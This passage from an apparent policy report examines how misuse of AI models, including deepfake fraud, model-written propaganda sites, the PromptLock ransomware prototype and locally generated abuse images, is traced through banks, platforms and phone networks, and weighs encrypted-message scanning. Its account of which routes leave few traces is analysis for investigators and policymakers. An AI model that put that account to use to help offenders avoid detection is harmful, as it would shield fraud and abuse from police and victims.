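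The political consultant Steve Kramer was publicly identified as the man behind the calls after a magician told NBC News that Kramer had paid him to make the recording. The magician had used a hosted voice service, but the calls would have left the same phone records if he had cloned the voice on a laptop. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

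Banks have stronger records because they check who their customers are. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million to five bank accounts after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. Police could start their investigation with those accounts, without analyzing the video. But such accounts often belong to people who lend them out, and money can leave them within hours.

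Banks can also help connect cases that victims see as separate. In November 2024 the US Treasury's financial crime unit asked banks to use a common phrase in their reports of suspected deepfake fraud, so that investigators could search for related reports. It also listed warning signs, such as identity photographs that don't match and customers who log in from unexpected places. Most of these signs concern the account, so banks can use them whether the fraudster ran a model locally or used a hosted one.

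An influence campaign may leave no audience payments to trace, but it needs many accounts or websites. Recorded Future, a company that tracks online threats, reported in September 2025 that a pro-Russian network of fake news sites was using altered versions of Meta's Llama 3, run on its own servers, to write articles. Analysts could still connect the sites through shared infrastructure and repeated stories. They linked the network to a former Florida deputy sheriff in Moscow. The Washington Post had earlier reported on documents describing payments to him from a Russian military intelligence officer. He has denied working for the Russian government.

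This is one of the clearest examples of an operation that remained traceable after it moved to models it controlled. It needed to publish for years under related names, which gave analysts plenty to compare. A person who posts a few generated comments from one account leaves them much less to compare. Platforms also have to avoid mistaking a real political group for a covert campaign just because its members post the same slogans at the same time.

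### PromptLock and malicious software that calls a model

On August 27, 2025, the Slovak security company ESET (2025) announced the discovery of PromptLock, which it called the first ransomware powered by AI. Ransomware usually encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. PromptLock sent its built-in prompts to a language model, which wrote the attack code while the program ran. The program could then determine whether to copy or encrypt files.

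The ransomware used a freely available OpenAI model, according to Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025). Because it called a copy outside OpenAI's control, OpenAI had no log of the requests and no account to close.

ESET could identify the model because the program had to call it by name, and its analysts could also read the prompts. They could not tell who had written the software. Early versions had appeared on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking, but ESET had seen no real attacks and thought the software might be an experiment. The Bitcoin address in the prompts appeared to belong to Bitcoin's anonymous creator, so it offered no payment trail.

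PromptLock was a prototype from a study at New York University's engineering school. The Hacker News (2025) carried ESET's correction that it was not working malware released by criminals. Analysts had identified the model within days, but they learned who wrote PromptLock when its academic creators contacted ESET, which a criminal gang would be unlikely to do.

A real attack would leave more evidence. The gang would need a way into the victim's network, a working payment address and a channel for negotiation. If the victim's computer couldn't run the model, the software would have to contact a machine that could, and that connection might lead investigators to a rented server. The generated code may change from one attack to the next, but the same prompts in two samples suggest a common origin.

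Malware that calls a hosted model can also be investigated through the company that runs the model. In July 2025, Ukraine's government computer emergency team described malware that requested commands from a Qwen model through Hugging Face's online service. Qwen is open-weight, but here a company ran it. The malware carried access tokens for the service, so Hugging Face could block the tokens and check which accounts had created them.

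### Misuse that needs no distribution

Advice, plans and code from a local model can cause harm without ever passing through a platform. Someone might ask the model how to follow a former partner, word a threat before making it by phone, or choose a target.

If a plan made with AI leads to a visible crime, police can start from the crime. In January 2025 a soldier blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas. Police identified him from the vehicle's rental records and documents in the wreck, and later learned that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. If he had used a local model, the same evidence would have identified him, but investigators would have needed one of his devices to learn that he had used AI.

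Some misuse of local models goes undetected. A stalking victim may never discover how the stalker found her new address. A company may not know that anyone copied its files. If police prevent an attack by arresting the suspect for another reason and can't unlock the computer, they may never learn what role AI played.

The cases in this section are the ones that were discovered, so they can't show how many people go undetected. Suppose 1,000 people make illegal images at home and share them, and another 1,000 make them and share nothing. If police catch 10% of the first group and 0.5% of the second, they will have 100 cases with sharing and 5 without. About 95% of the known offenders would be sharers, although only half of all offenders share. These numbers are invented, but they show why a long list of traces through Instagram or a payment site is weak evidence about people who avoid both.

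### Distribution as a chokepoint

The table applies the five tests from the gun comparison to four ways of reaching people.

| Test | Large platform | Bank | Phone network | Private forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Yes | Yes | Mostly, though some carriers are small | No |
| Repeated need | For every new audience | For every payment | For every call | For every exchange |
| Hard to copy | Yes, because of its audience | Yes | Yes | No |
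| Misuse distinguishable from lawful use | Abuse images yes, propaganda rarely | Partly, from payment patterns | Partly, from calling patterns | Often, from its subject |
| Record names a person | An account, perhaps a false one | A checked customer, perhaps a lender | A customer, sometimes several companies back | Rarely, unless it takes payment |

Controls at banks, phone networks and large platforms work better than any control on local models because criminals have to keep using those services. Every fraud needs a way to collect money, so a rule for banks also works against fraudsters who have spent years using a model that doesn't mark its outputs.

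Private forums are a poor source of evidence, although police can join them under cover or seize them, as Operation Cumberland illustrates. Forum members may also be less likely to be reported, because nobody there objects to the material. According to Jacques, Britain's National Crime Agency has warned that policing alone cannot deal with AI-generated abuse images.

### Scanning and encrypted messages

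Meta could act on Anderegg's messages because it knew what was in them. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message. The company running the service still has the accounts, the times and usually the network addresses, but it can't compare a picture with a list of known images or run a classifier on it.

One proposal is to scan images on the phone before they are encrypted. Supporters argue that the scan could be limited to confirmed abuse images, so the company would learn nothing about other messages. Local generation weakens that compromise because newly made pictures are not on any list of confirmed images. To find them, the phone would have to run a classifier on every private photograph, which would produce false alerts. Outsiders would also find a classifier harder to check than the list in Apple's abandoned photo-checking plan.

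The European Commission proposed a law in 2022 that could have required messaging services to search for abuse images. In November 2025 the EU's national governments agreed on a negotiating position that dropped compulsory scanning. American law leaves these searches voluntary, partly for constitutional reasons. If Congress ordered companies to search their customers' files, courts might treat the companies as agents of the government and require a warrant.

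Even voluntary scanning by a platform can be challenged as an unreasonable search. In May 2026 the Seventh Circuit rejected an appeal from a man serving ten years who argued that the Dropbox files behind his conviction came from such a search. Bloomberg Law's *Dropbox Fine Print Consent Dooms Child Porn Conviction Challenge* (2026) noted that appeals courts disagree about whether accepting a company's terms counts as consent to a search.

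Scanning reduces privacy for everyone who sends messages, including abuse victims, journalists' sources and teenagers with embarrassing photographs. An offender who already runs a model offline might also switch to a messaging program without the scanner. The strongest argument for scanning is that it could catch less careful offenders, several of whom appear in the cases above. That benefit is hard to weigh because nobody knows how many of them police would have found anyway.

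Reports from recipients intrude much less on privacy. A person who receives a threat or an abusive picture can already see it, and can pass it to the platform or the police without anyone breaking the encryption. WhatsApp, for example, receives the last few messages from a chat when a user reports it. Reporting works for harassment and many frauds, where the recipient is a victim with a reason to complain, but not when both people want the material.
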